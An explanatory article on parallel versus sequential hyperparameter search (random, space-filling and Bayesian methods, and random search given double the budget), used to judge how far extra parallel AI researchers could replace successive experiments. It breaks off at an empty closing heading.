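# Parallel and sequential hyperparameter search as evidence on how far parallel AI labor can replace successive experiments

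## What it means to run experiments in parallel or in sequence

A hyperparameter is a setting that a developer chooses before training a machine-learning model, rather than one the model learns during training. Examples include the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and the number of layers in a neural network. A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters being tuned, and the search space is the set of configurations that a search may try, which a person or program fixes in advance. Hyperparameter search tries to find a good configuration in that space. People normally can't predict from the settings alone how well the trained model will do, so a search tests configurations by training a model with each one and scoring the result.

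Hyperparameter experiments can run side by side or one after another. If a laboratory could add AI researchers at will, but each experiment still took as long as before, could it run more experiments at once instead of waiting for one result before designing the next? Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of researchers can remove the time that sequential steps take, and that hardly anyone has studied how tight this limit is. Most of the five AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said the running time of experiments would be the main constraint, even with 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast.

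Hyperparameter search is a small part of AI research, but it allows a cleaner comparison of parallel and sequential experiments than most other parts. One reason is that its outcome is a number. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as minimizing a function f(λ), where λ is a configuration and f(λ) is, for instance, the error that a model trained with λ makes on data held back from training. The problems are also repeatable. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest whose final stage ran each search program 30 times on each of 60 problems, so that the spread between repeats would show the effect of luck. A laboratory could hardly do that with a whole research program. Finally, methods that adapt to different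 degrees can be run on the same problem with the same budget. Some use no results until the end, while others use each result to choose the next trial. However, the search space in these problems has already been defined, and in open-ended research defining it is a good part of the work.

### One search on three schedules

A trial is the training and scoring of one configuration. A round is a set of trials that the searcher chooses before knowing any of their results. The searcher may use those results to choose the next round. The batch size of a search is the number of trials that run at the same time in one round. Machine-learning papers also use "batch size" for the number of examples in a training step.

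The contest that Turner and colleagues describe allowed 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of 8. In each round the program suggested eight configurations, the organizers' software trained and scored all eight, and the program received the scores before suggesting the next eight. It had 40 seconds of computing time per round to choose its suggestions. The same 128 trials could also run as a single round of 128, or as 128 rounds of one. If every trial took an hour, the three schedules would compare as follows.

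| Schedule | Machines in use | Total compute | Training time elapsed | Thinking time at 40 seconds a round | Results available when choosing the last trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 128 | 128 | 128 machine-hours | 1 hour | 40 seconds | 0 |
| 16 rounds of 8 | 8 | 128 machine-hours | 16 hours | about 11 minutes | 120 |
| 128 rounds of 1 | 1 | 128 machine-hours | 128 hours | about 85 minutes | 127 |

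The top row is a one-shot search. It has a single round, so no trial depends on the result of another. The schedules in the rows below it take longer, but they let the program use results from earlier rounds to choose later trials. In the middle schedule, the program has 120 scores available when it chooses its final eight trials.

Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the one before. Counted in rounds, it is 1, 16 and 128 for the three schedules, provided the search uses the results of earlier rounds to choose later trials. A laboratory with one machine might run 128 randomly chosen configurations one at a time over five days, but the serial depth of that search is still 1, because running them all at once would have given the same answer.

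Each trial also has serial depth, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Extra machines let a laboratory run more of these chains of steps at once, but as Trammell points out, shortening a single chain takes a technical advance such as faster chips. This is why even the one-shot search takes an hour.

### Compute, elapsed time and thinking

The table includes three quantities that are easy to confuse. Total compute is the machine time that all the trials use. Elapsed time is how long the laboratory waits for the final answer. The thinking between rounds is the work of reading results and choosing the next trials, whether a person, a search program or an AI agent does it. With R rounds of B parallel trials, a training time of t per trial and a thinking time of h per round, total compute is R × B × t and elapsed time is R × (t + h). Running the same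 trials in fewer rounds reduces elapsed time without changing total compute, as long as the laboratory has enough machines to run all the trials in a round at once.

More or faster AI researchers directly reduce h. How much that helps depends on how h compares with t, which varies a great deal between kinds of work. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where tests were short, an AI agent repeatedly edited and tested a program, and spent 25.6 of 62.2 hours (41%) reading, planning and editing between tests. If that thinking had taken no time, the work would have finished about 1.7 times as fast. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), where agents carried research projects through to a finished paper, the experiment stage took 67–83% of the elapsed time, so making every other stage instantaneous would give a speedup of only 1.2 to 1.5 times. (The agents spent some of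 that stage repairing their own experiments, so the share that was pure machine time is probably lower.) When t takes up most of each round, saving much time requires running fewer rounds, which means giving up some of the information that later rounds would have used.

The formula simplifies real schedules, in which a round lasts as long as its slowest trial and the other machines stand idle until it ends. Many laboratories therefore run trials asynchronously, starting a new one whenever a machine becomes free. Franceschi and colleagues note that with W machines, the searcher must then choose each new configuration while up to W − 1 results are still outstanding, and may pick one nearly identical to a trial already under way.

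### Choosing trials and cutting them short

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways a search can adapt, which it calls configuration selection and configuration evaluation.

Adaptive selection means using earlier results to choose which configurations to try next. The standard example is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts a score for every untried configuration and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A separate rule then picks the next configuration by balancing good predicted scores against high uncertainty, since an uncertain region might contain a better configuration.

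Adaptive allocation means using partial results to choose which running trials get more training. In successive halving, the simplest version, the searcher starts many configurations, gives each the same small amount of training, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors until one remains. This is not a one-shot search even if all the configurations are drawn at random at the start, because how long each one trains depends on how the others are doing.

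Adaptive selection usually waits for complete trials before choosing the next ones, so 16 rounds take as long as 16 consecutive training runs. Adaptive allocation makes its decisions while the runs are in progress. If the laboratory has enough machines and can pause and resume runs, the winning configuration finishes in roughly the time of one ordinary training run, and the main effect is to reduce the compute used on weaker configurations. However, adaptive allocation may drop a configuration that starts slowly but would have finished well. A search can use both approaches, and some methods do.

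### What random trials can do alone

Random search is a baseline for measuring how much adaptation helps. It draws each configuration independently from a fixed distribution over the search space, so its chance of finding a good one can be calculated with simple probability.

Rank all the configurations in the space from best to worst, and call the best fraction q the target, so that a random draw lands in it with probability q. One trial misses the target with probability 1 − q. The draws are independent, so n trials all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

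1 − (1 − q)^n.

Franceschi and colleagues trace the argument to work by Brooks in 1958. For a 95% chance, n is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), rounded up.

| Target | Trials needed for a 95% chance | Chance of a hit with 128 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Best 5% (q = 0.05) | 59 | 99.9% |
| Best 1% (q = 0.01) | 299 | 72% |
| Best 0.1% (q = 0.001) | 2,995 | 12% |

For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, so the number of trials needed is about 3/q. A target one tenth the size therefore takes ten times as many trials. Raising the certainty from 95% to 99% adds far fewer trials, since it only changes the 3 to 4.6.

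The derivation does not depend on the order of the trials. A laboratory with 2,995 machines could run them all at once and have a 95% chance of finding a top-0.1% configuration in the time of one training run. Google's *Quasi-random search*, part of its tuning guide, states that for non-adaptive methods in general, running the trials in parallel or in sequence makes no statistical difference. Extra rounds therefore help only when the search uses earlier results to choose later trials.

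The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula either, which can make random search look better than it is. Adding hyperparameters can still make the search harder by lowering q. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a space where a good configuration must have each important hyperparameter in the right half of its range. With three important hyperparameters, q is 1/8, and 23 trials are enough for a 95% chance of finding a good configuration. With ten, q is 1/1,024, and the same chance requires 3,067 trials.

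A high rank also doesn't measure how much better the model is. The best 0.1% of configurations might beat the best 5% by a margin that users would notice, or by less than the difference between two training runs that differ only in random seed. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, work out how rank and quality are related close to the best configuration. In that region, the loss (the error score, lower being better) rises roughly with the square of the distance from the best point. The configurations whose loss is within a gap g of the best possible then fill an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √g. Its volume, and so the fraction q of random draws that land in it, is proportional to g^(d/2), where d is the effective number of hyperparameters, or the number of independent directions in which the loss changes. The gap is therefore proportional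 to q^(2/d).

When a search moves from the best 5% to the best 0.1%, its rank improves fiftyfold. The remaining gap also shrinks fiftyfold if d is 2, but only by a factor of about 2.7 if d is 8. In either case, the rank does not show whether the original gap was large enough to matter.

### The random-search equivalent

Studies use different models, scores and budgets, so comparing their results requires a common measure. The measure most directly relevant to parallel work is the random-search equivalent, the number of random trials needed to match the result of a given adaptive search.

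Calculating how many times as many trials random search needs to match a contestant requires a curve of how random search improves as trials accumulate. Lourie and colleagues define this tuning curve as the median, over many repeated searches, of the best score after k trials. Turner and colleagues used the mean. They pooled 256 random searches of 128 trials each, which gave 32,768 random trials per problem and a curve that extends far beyond the 128 trials that contestants had. They then found the number of random trials at which the curve reached a contestant's average score and divided it by 128. The mean and the median can give different answers, because a few very bad runs lower the mean much more than the median.

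Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adaptive search runs 16 rounds of 8 trials and ends with a score that random search reaches after 512 trials. The random-search equivalent is 512 trials, four times the 128 that the adaptive search ran. If each trial takes an hour, a laboratory could reach that score with 8 machines in 16 hours or with 512 machines in one hour. The second option would use four times the compute and finish in a sixteenth of the time. Parallel trials can replace successive ones in this sense, and the random-search equivalent is the number of parallel trials needed.

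Matching an adaptive search can take many more random trials even when the adaptive search improves the loss only slightly. Random search approaches the best possible loss more and more slowly, and under the relation above, halving the remaining gap takes 2^(d/2) times as many trials. If an adaptive search ends with half the gap of a random search of equal length, the random search would need twice as many trials to match it when d is 2 and 32 times as many when d is 10, even though the gap is halved in both cases.

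Some comparisons skip the curve and give random search twice the adaptive method's budget. Jamieson does this in *Hyperband*, a web post about the method of the same name. The test shows only whether random search needs more or less than double the adaptive method's budget to match it, but it takes little compute and is hard to misread.

A single round of trials can do better than random search. Independent draws sometimes land close together and leave whole regions of the search space empty, which a planned set of trials would avoid. The number of random trials needed to match a sequential search may therefore overstate how many parallel trials a well-designed round would need.

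## Grid, random and space-filling search in a single round

The simplest planned set of trials is a grid, in which the searcher picks a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Three values for each of two hyperparameters make nine trials. Each extra hyperparameter multiplies the number of trials needed, so if the total is fixed, the grid can soon include only very few values of each. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials over six hyperparameters. A grid of that size can test about two values of each, while 60 random trials test 60 values of each.

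### When only a few hyperparameters matter

In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued that the score usually has a low effective dimension, meaning it depends mostly on a few of the hyperparameters and hardly changes with the others. A grid with two values of each of the six hyperparameters might be a reasonable use of the budget if all six affected the score about equally, but they argued that this is rare.

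When a model's score depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on a second setting, a three-by-three grid trains nine models but tests only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine. If the good learning rates fill a tenth of the range, and that tenth could lie anywhere in it, three evenly spaced values include a good one a third of the time, and nine random values do so 61% of the time.

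A searcher who knew that only the learning rate mattered would beat both methods by trying nine evenly spaced values of it, which would hit the good tenth 90% of the time. Random search is useful because people usually don't know in advance which hyperparameters matter.

### Bergstra and Bengio's experiments

Bergstra and Bengio repeated a tuning job that Larochelle and colleagues had done with grid search in 2007. They trained neural networks with one hidden layer to classify small images. Five of the eight data sets were versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, some with the digits rotated or placed over noise or photographs. In two others, the task was to tell whether a rectangle was tall or wide, and in the last, whether a white shape was convex. The search covered seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the scale of the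 initial weights. The 2007 grid searches averaged 100 trials per data set.

Bergstra and Bengio drew 256 independent random configurations for each data set, so they could divide the trials into many smaller searches, such as 32 searches of 8 trials, and see how much the results varied. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat the grid searches with about a twelfth of the compute. This comparison uses only the 71 of the 256 trials that, like the grid searches, left the images unprocessed. Random search reduced the compute needed but not the number of rounds, since a laboratory with enough machines could have run either search in a single round.

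They also searched a larger space of nine hyperparameters, including ways of preprocessing the images. Many of the preprocessing methods made the model worse, and random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better models than those found in the smaller space. Adding just four levels of one preprocessing option to the grids would have raised their average size to 500 trials.

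To see why random search did so well, they fitted a statistical model that estimated how sharply the score changed with each hyperparameter. Between one and four of the seven hyperparameters mattered on each data set. The learning rate always did, but the others varied. For example, the number of hidden units mattered on one data set and the penalty on large weights on another. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters would need 256 trials, and it might cover the wrong four on the next data set. Two random trials were often enough for a reasonable result when only one or two hyperparameters mattered, but it took at least eight when three or four did.

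The same paper includes an early comparison with step-by-step search. Larochelle and colleagues had also tuned deep belief networks, an older kind of multi-layer network with up to 32 hyperparameters in this case. They did this partly by hand, running small grids and using the results to decide what to try next, with an average of 41 trials per data set. Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on each of the eight data sets. Compared with the hand-tuned three-layer networks, the random search found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. (The paper's abstract counts seven data sets.)

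So about three times as many trials, which could all have run at once, nearly made up for the lack of an expert's successive choices. The expert probably drew on more than the 41 trials, because experience from the earlier data sets carried over to the later ones. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and colleagues (2011) had already found random search unreliable for these networks and obtained better results on the hardest cases with adaptive methods.

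### Spreading the trials out

A space-filling design chooses all the trials together so that they don't cluster as random draws can, still without using any results.

Latin hypercube sampling does this one hyperparameter at a time. For nine trials, it divides each hyperparameter's range into nine equal slices and places one trial in each slice, pairing the slices of different hyperparameters at random. In the example above, this raises the chance of hitting the good tenth of learning rates from 61% to 78%, which random search would need about 14 trials to match. Random pairing can still put all nine trials along a diagonal.

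A Halton sequence places each new trial in a gap that the earlier ones left. Values for the first hyperparameter come from writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, then putting each number's digits in reverse order after the binary point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on. The second hyperparameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and later ones the successive primes. A large base needs many trials to cover its range evenly, so later hyperparameters get worse coverage, though scrambling the digits reduces the problem. A Hammersley design spaces the first hyperparameter evenly, which requires fixing the number of trials beforehand, and uses Halton values for the rest. Sobol sequences are similar but use base 2 for every hyperparameter.

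Early evidence showed little advantage for these designs over random search. Bergstra and Bengio simulated a search for a hidden target that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. The Sobol sequence beat random search by a few percentage points, and Latin hypercube sampling did no better than random. Random search finds such a target 87% of the time with 200 trials, so an improvement of three points would be equal to the gain from about 25 more random trials. The review *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) likewise concluded that neither design seems to beat random sampling significantly.

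In *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (2017), Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues reported larger gains on real neural networks, mostly language models. They recommended a Hammersley design with scrambled digits, shifted by a random amount. Their measure is based on how often the design beats a random search of the same size. If one random search runs twice as many trials as another, it has a two-thirds chance of finding the best result, because it runs two thirds of all the trials. They therefore count a design that beats an equal-sized random search two thirds of the time as worth twice its number of random trials. The table converts their results to that ratio.

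| Hyperparameters and ranges | Trials per search | Random trials that each trial was worth | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, wide | 5–12 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 3, wide | 25–145 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 3, partly narrowed | 40–200 | 1.5 | No |
| 3, narrow | 5–47 | 0.5 | No |
| 3, narrow | 48–73 | 1.9 | No |
| 3, narrow, shorter training | 20–30 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 5, modified network | 10–100 | 1.6 | Yes |
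| 7 | 20 | 1.6 | No |
| 7 | 30 | 1.0 | No |

Most of the ratios lie between 1 and 3. The 4.5 comes from very small searches over very wide ranges, and the advantage nearly disappeared with more trials over the same ranges. The measure also counts wins regardless of size, so a design that often wins narrowly gets a high ratio. For searches of fewer than ten trials, Bousquet and colleagues themselves lean towards Latin hypercube sampling.

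There is a mathematical reason to expect a limit on how much space-filling designs can improve on random search. *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search* (Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues, 2019) compares how far the best configuration lies from the nearest trial under different designs. With n trials and d hyperparameters, that distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) under random search. Latin hypercube, Halton and Hammersley designs have the same rate with a different constant. For a given number of hyperparameters, a better design can therefore make each trial worth some fixed multiple of a random one, but adding machines does not increase that multiple.

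### Searching closer to the centre

Cauwet and colleagues looked for a larger gain by changing the distribution of the trials. Suppose a searcher has tuned many similar models and knows that the best value of each hyperparameter tends to follow a bell curve around the middle of its range. This bell curve is the prior over the optimum. Drawing the trials from the prior is a poor choice when there are many hyperparameters, though it seems natural.

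If each of d hyperparameters has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance from the centre to the best configuration is about d. A random draw is about as far from the centre, but almost always in a different direction, so its squared distance from the best configuration is about 2d. The centre is therefore a better guess than nearly all of the draws. With 100 hyperparameters, the bound in their proof implies it takes at least about 7,800 draws before the nearest one is typically closer to the best configuration than the centre is. With only a few hyperparameters, the centre's advantage is small.

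The remedy, called recentering, pulls all the trials towards the centre. The pull is stronger with more hyperparameters and weaker with more trials. On artificial problems with 3 to 600 variables and a known prior, designs with recentering won in most combinations of problem size and budget.

When nobody knows where the best configuration is likely to be, they recommend drawing from a Cauchy distribution, which puts more trials near the edges of a bounded range, or far out if there is no bound. One reason is that experts sometimes misjudge the range and the best value is extreme. On an image-generation model with 12 hyperparameters, drawing this way improved all three designs they tried. Recentering did not help on a set of real-world problems where nobody had put the variables on sensible scales, so its benefit depends on knowing roughly where to look. Most of their comparisons record which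 method won most often, so the results don't show how many extra random trials would give the same improvement.

### Why people still choose a single round

Bergstra and Bengio's reasons in 2012 for choosing random search over adaptive search were mostly practical. Because random trials are independent, a laboratory can stop early, add machines halfway through or ignore a crashed trial and still have a valid random search. An adaptive search needs a central program to track finished, running and failed trials. By 2020 several software packages offered adaptive search, but in *Hyperparameter Optimization via Sequential Uniform Designs*, Yang and Zhang (2020) still described most practical methods as non-sequential, because they are easy to use and can run many trials in parallel.

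*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), which includes Google's page on quasi-random search, focuses more on what a researcher can learn from the results. It recommends quasi-random search (using, for example, a shifted, scrambled Halton sequence) while a researcher is still exploring a problem, and Bayesian optimization once the problem is well understood and only the score matters.

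One of Google's reasons is that the researcher can change the measure of success afterwards without rerunning any trials, since none were chosen to do well on the old measure. Even coverage also makes the results easier to interpret. If the best trial lies at the edge of the range, the range is probably too narrow. In an adaptive search, the same result might arise because a few unlucky early trials led the search to neglect the middle. A non-adaptive search is also easier to reproduce months later, when the software may have changed.

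Google adds, anecdotally, that adaptive methods rarely beat a quasi-random search with twice the budget when many trials run in parallel, because few results are available to inform new trials. Google considers Bayesian optimization much more attractive when a laboratory can run only a few trials at a time but many in sequence.

The result of a single round still depends on luck. Google's guide gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier tuned with 100 trials, and resamples those trials to imitate smaller searches. With 20 trials, the difference between a lucky and an unlucky search was probably still larger than the usual difference between two training runs with identical settings.

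Newer teaching texts give similar advice. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) presents random search as a critical baseline that parallelizes well, but warns that random draws may miss the best option of a categorical hyperparameter. This is evidence of what newcomers learn, but large AI laboratories may work differently.

### Where the search space comes from

The single-round searches in Google's guide are steps in a longer sequence. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, another part of the guide, recommends repeated rounds, with researchers revising the search space between them. It advises them to widen a range when the best trials sit at its edge, and to change the space when a large share of the trials fail. The results of a search don't affect which trials it runs, but the researcher uses them to design the next search.

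Some of random search's success may come from earlier work of this kind. Random search does surprisingly well in neural architecture search, where the hyperparameters describe the structure of the network. Franceschi and colleagues suggest this may be because years of experiments on a few standard data sets had already produced well-tuned search spaces.

Bousquet and colleagues searched a wide space, with learning rates from 0.001 to 3,000, and a narrow one, with learning rates from 0.5 to 30. The narrow space also had a smaller range for a second hyperparameter, which limits the size of each training update, and the same range for the third. On logarithmic scales, the narrow space covers about a tenth of the wide one. If it contains all the good configurations, random search within it needs about a tenth as many trials to do equally well, a larger saving than any design in the table achieved.

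## Bayesian optimization against random search with double the budget

A researcher who narrows a search space between rounds is using earlier results to choose the next trials. Bayesian optimization does this automatically, and can do it after every trial. Its statistical model, called the surrogate, predicts how different configurations will perform. An acquisition function then scores each prediction by how useful that trial would be, and the method uses these scores to pick the next configuration.

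The search starts with a few random or evenly spread trials, because the surrogate needs some scores to fit. The program then fits the surrogate to those scores, predicts a mean and an uncertainty for untried configurations, finds the configuration with the highest acquisition value, and trains a model with it. It adds the new score to the data and repeats these steps until the budget runs out. A prediction takes far less time than a training run, so the program can check thousands of configurations for each model it trains.

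### Predicting untried configurations

The traditional surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations get similar scores. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity in scores fades as two configurations become more different.

The simplest case has one finished trial. Suppose the scores are scaled so that, before any trials, the model predicts a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every configuration. If the first trial scores y, the model then predicts a mean of c × y and a variance of 1 − c² for another configuration whose score has a correlation of c with the first. If y is −1 (a low error, which is good), a close neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 has a predicted score of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A distant configuration with a correlation of 0.1 has a predicted score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.99, almost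 the same as before the trial.

With many trials, the calculation has to allow for overlap between them, since two nearly identical trials provide little more information than one. Feurer and Hutter's textbook chapter *Hyperparameter Optimization* gives the general formulas for scores without noise:

μ = kᵀK⁻¹y and σ² = k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here y lists the scores so far, K holds the covariance between every pair of finished trials, k holds the covariance between the new configuration and each finished trial, and k₀ is the variance before any trials. Multiplying by the inverse of K corrects for overlap in the information from finished trials.

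### Expected improvement

A common acquisition function is expected improvement. If the lowest error so far is f_min and a new trial has an error of y, the improvement is f_min − y, or zero if the new trial is no better. Expected improvement averages this over all the errors that the surrogate considers possible, weighted by their probability. When the prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is

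EI = (f_min − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (f_min − μ) / σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A lower predicted error or a higher uncertainty raises the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest error so far is 10% and the program is choosing between two configurations.

| Configuration | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 10% | Expected improvement |
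|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8% | 0.1 points | 98% | 0.20 points |
| B | 10.5% | 2 points | 40% | 0.57 points |

Configuration A is almost certain to help, but only by about 0.2 points. The surrogate predicts that B will be worse than the current best, yet B has nearly three times the expected improvement, because it could be several points better and a failure uses only one trial. The program therefore trains B. If B's error is 12%, the surrogate raises its predicted errors for configurations near B, the uncertainty of those predictions falls, and A may well be the next choice.

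### SMAC and TPE

Gaussian processes are poorly suited to some hyperparameter searches. The time to fit one grows with the cube of the number of trials, so fitting takes eight times as long with twice as many trials. Standard kernels also work poorly with categorical choices and with conditional hyperparameters, which matter only if another hyperparameter has a certain value. For example, the number of units in a network's fourth layer has no effect if the network has three layers.

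SMAC, one of the programs in the comparison below, uses a random forest instead, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts configurations into groups by tests such as whether the learning rate is below 0.01, and predicts a score for each group. SMAC uses the average of the trees' predictions as the mean and their spread as the uncertainty. Random forests handle categorical and conditional hyperparameters without special treatment and stay fast with many trials, but Feurer and Hutter report that Gaussian processes do better on small spaces of purely numerical hyperparameters.

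The Tree Parzen Estimator (TPE) divides the finished trials into a good group, usually the best 15%, and a bad group with the rest. It estimates the density of each group across the search space and proposes configurations where the good trials are dense relative to the bad ones, without predicting a score for each configuration. After 100 trials, for instance, it would look for learning rates that are common among the best 15 and rare among the other 85. The ratio of the two densities is related to expected improvement. The standard version estimates the densities one hyperparameter at a time, which is simple but can miss values that only work well together.

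### The comparison on 117 datasets

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization and Infinitely Many Armed Bandits* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) compared SMAC and TPE on 117 datasets with random search and with "random 2×", which is random search given twice the budget of the other methods. The paper also introduced a competing method, Hyperband, which speeds up random search by stopping weak trials early.

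The test problems came from a system by Feurer and others that automates the whole process of building a classifier. In their fuller 2018 account, Li and colleagues describe a choice of 15 classifiers, 14 ways to preprocess the features and 4 ways to preprocess the data, with 110 hyperparameters in total. They gave each search one hour per dataset, limited each configuration to six minutes, and repeated every search 20 times on every dataset.

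Most of the 110 hyperparameters are irrelevant to any one configuration, since the settings of one classifier don't matter when the search picks another. In a web post about Hyperband, Li and colleagues put the effective dimension at about 15 to answer the possible objection that no method can learn much about a space with more dimensions than it has trials. On more than half of the datasets, random search completed at least 200 trials in the hour, and on a quarter it completed 400.

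SMAC and TPE ranked better than random search, but random search with double the budget ranked better than both. Li and colleagues found few exceptions among the datasets.

### Ranks and error rates

Li and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset by their average error over the 20 repeats, with rank 1 for the lowest error, then averaged each method's ranks over all the datasets. Averaging over repeats removes much of the luck, so a method with a tiny but steady advantage can come first on most datasets.

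Average ranks don't show the size of that advantage. If one method beats another by 0.01 percentage points on 80 datasets and loses by 1 point on 20 others, its average rank is 1.2 against 1.8, even though its average error is about 0.19 points higher.

To see how large the differences were, Li and colleagues picked 12 of the 117 datasets at random and plotted the test error after one hour. None of SMAC, TPE and random search was clearly better than the others. They concluded that the Bayesian methods may beat random search consistently, but only by a negligible amount. The 2018 paper plots the difference from random search on all 117 datasets, and with few exceptions it is less than half a percentage point in either direction.

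Some of the Bayesian methods' advantage also disappeared on new data. A search picks configurations by their error on a validation set, and Li and colleagues then measured the best configuration's error on a separate test set. SMAC and TPE led Hyperband by more on the validation set than on the test set, which suggests that they had partly overfit the validation data.

The 2018 paper includes three other experiments with the doubled random search.

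| Problem | Hyperparameters | Budget per search | Result against random search with twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers, 117 datasets | 110 (effective dimension about 15) | 1 hour | SMAC and TPE ranked worse |
| Neural networks, 3 image datasets | 8 | 50 full training runs | SMAC, TPE and Spearmint did not consistently do better |
| Kernel classifier, 1 image dataset | 6 | 12 hours | SMAC and TPE did about as well |
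| Approximate kernel classifier, 1 image dataset | 3 | 12 hours | The Bayesian methods did worse |

Li and colleagues left Spearmint, a program that uses Gaussian processes, out of the 117-dataset comparison because it can't handle conditional hyperparameters. The best-known of the four results therefore doesn't test the traditional form of Bayesian optimization. In the neural network experiment, a version of SMAC that also stopped unpromising runs early consistently beat random search with double the budget.

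### Why the Bayesian methods gained so little

Jamieson listed several weaknesses of Bayesian optimization in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2026), a Test of Time award talk at the AISTATS machine-learning conference. Jamieson called the method a powerful idea that works well when there are up to about five dimensions and the score varies smoothly with the settings. But many problems have dozens of hyperparameters, and the number of trials a Gaussian process needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The same is true of random search, as the 2018 paper points out, so with many dimensions neither method can cover much of the space and their results tend to be similar.

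However, dimension can't explain the last row of the table, where the search had only three hyperparameters. Li and colleagues suggest that random search already covers such small spaces well, which would leave little for a cleverer method to gain. If that is right, Bayesian optimization has its best chance on problems that are too large to cover at random but low-dimensional enough for a surrogate to learn.

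Another weakness is that nobody knows beforehand how smooth the relationship is. A model whose kernel assumes too much smoothness will underestimate its uncertainty in regions with few trials, while one whose kernel assumes too little will gain almost no information from each trial. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical example in which a poor choice of kernel slows learning from a polynomial rate to a logarithmic one. To illustrate, going from 100 to 10,000 observations reduces an error proportional to 1/√n tenfold, but only halves an error proportional to 1/ln(n). This applies most directly to Gaussian processes, but SMAC and TPE make different assumptions that may also fit a given problem badly.

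The talk also mentions a warm-up period, the first 10 to 20 trials of a Gaussian-process search, which are more or less random because the program is still estimating its kernel's settings. If SMAC and TPE had a similar warm-up, it would have taken up 5–10% of a 200-trial search, too little to explain much on the datasets with hundreds of trials. On the largest datasets, where Li and colleagues could train only a handful of configurations in the hour, the whole search may have been warm-up, which would make a Bayesian method little more than random search.

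I find the small differences among good configurations the most informative explanation, because they also affect what doubling the budget means.

Doubling the number of random trials shrinks the gap to the best possible score by only about 9% when the effective number of hyperparameters is 15, according to the relation Lourie and colleagues derived.

So in 15 dimensions, a Bayesian method that reduced the gap by a tenth would have beaten the doubled random search, and one that halved it would have matched random search with about 180 times as many trials. Because SMAC and TPE lost to the doubled search, they typically reduced the gap by less than 9%. This estimate is rough because the relation holds near the best configuration and for hyperparameters that vary smoothly, while much of this search was a choice between different classifiers.

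Ten years later, Jamieson still presented the result as the "punchline" of the experiments, and described 200 to 400 trials as a range where Bayesian optimization should do well. When other researchers replaced Hyperband's random draws with choices by a method similar to TPE, he at first resisted the idea because of these weaknesses, but he now says it works very well in practice. He also said he had been told that developers of large language models train several small models, then make the best ones bigger and train them for longer. On that second-hand evidence, Jamieson and Talwalkar consider allocating compute more important in current practice than selecting hyperparameters.

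### The case for Bayesian optimization

The benchmark understates how well Feurer's complete system worked. It originally began its search on each dataset with configurations that had done well on similar datasets, and this improved the results of Bayesian optimization. Li and colleagues removed this feature to make the comparison with random search fair. That was reasonable for measuring what a search learns from its own trials, and random search could also draw from a distribution based on past datasets.

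The benchmark also made it hard for a better search method to stand out, because nearly all the differences were under half a point. Li and colleagues attribute the result partly to flaws in the benchmark and partly to the general difficulty of the optimization problem. In the web post, they accept that the 117 datasets don't represent all possible datasets but maintain that the comparison is valid and fair.

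Feurer and Hutter argue that guided methods usually outperform random search, and cite five earlier studies. Their theoretical example has N on/off hyperparameters, and each has a good and a bad setting regardless of how the others are set. Random search without repeats needs about 2^(N−1) trials on average to find the best configuration. A guided search can change one hyperparameter at a time, keep each change that helps, and finish in N + 1 trials. With ten hyperparameters, the guided search needs 11 trials and random search needs about 512.

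The example shows how much a search can gain from structure in the problem, but the gain doesn't require successive trials. Because the hyperparameters don't interact, a laboratory could run the starting configuration and all ten single changes at once, then combine the changes that helped. The search needs successive rounds only when the effect of one change depends on another.

More recent evidence also favours guided methods over random search. Kégl (2023), in *A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data*, tested all the search programs in Ray Tune, a popular software library, and found that most beat random search. Besides ranking the programs, Kégl scored each one on a scale from random search to full grid search, which gives some idea of the size of the improvement. SMAC and TPE also beat random search on an equal budget in the 117-dataset comparison.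 Turner and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion in favour of Bayesian optimization from the 2020 contest.

### The meaning of "twice"

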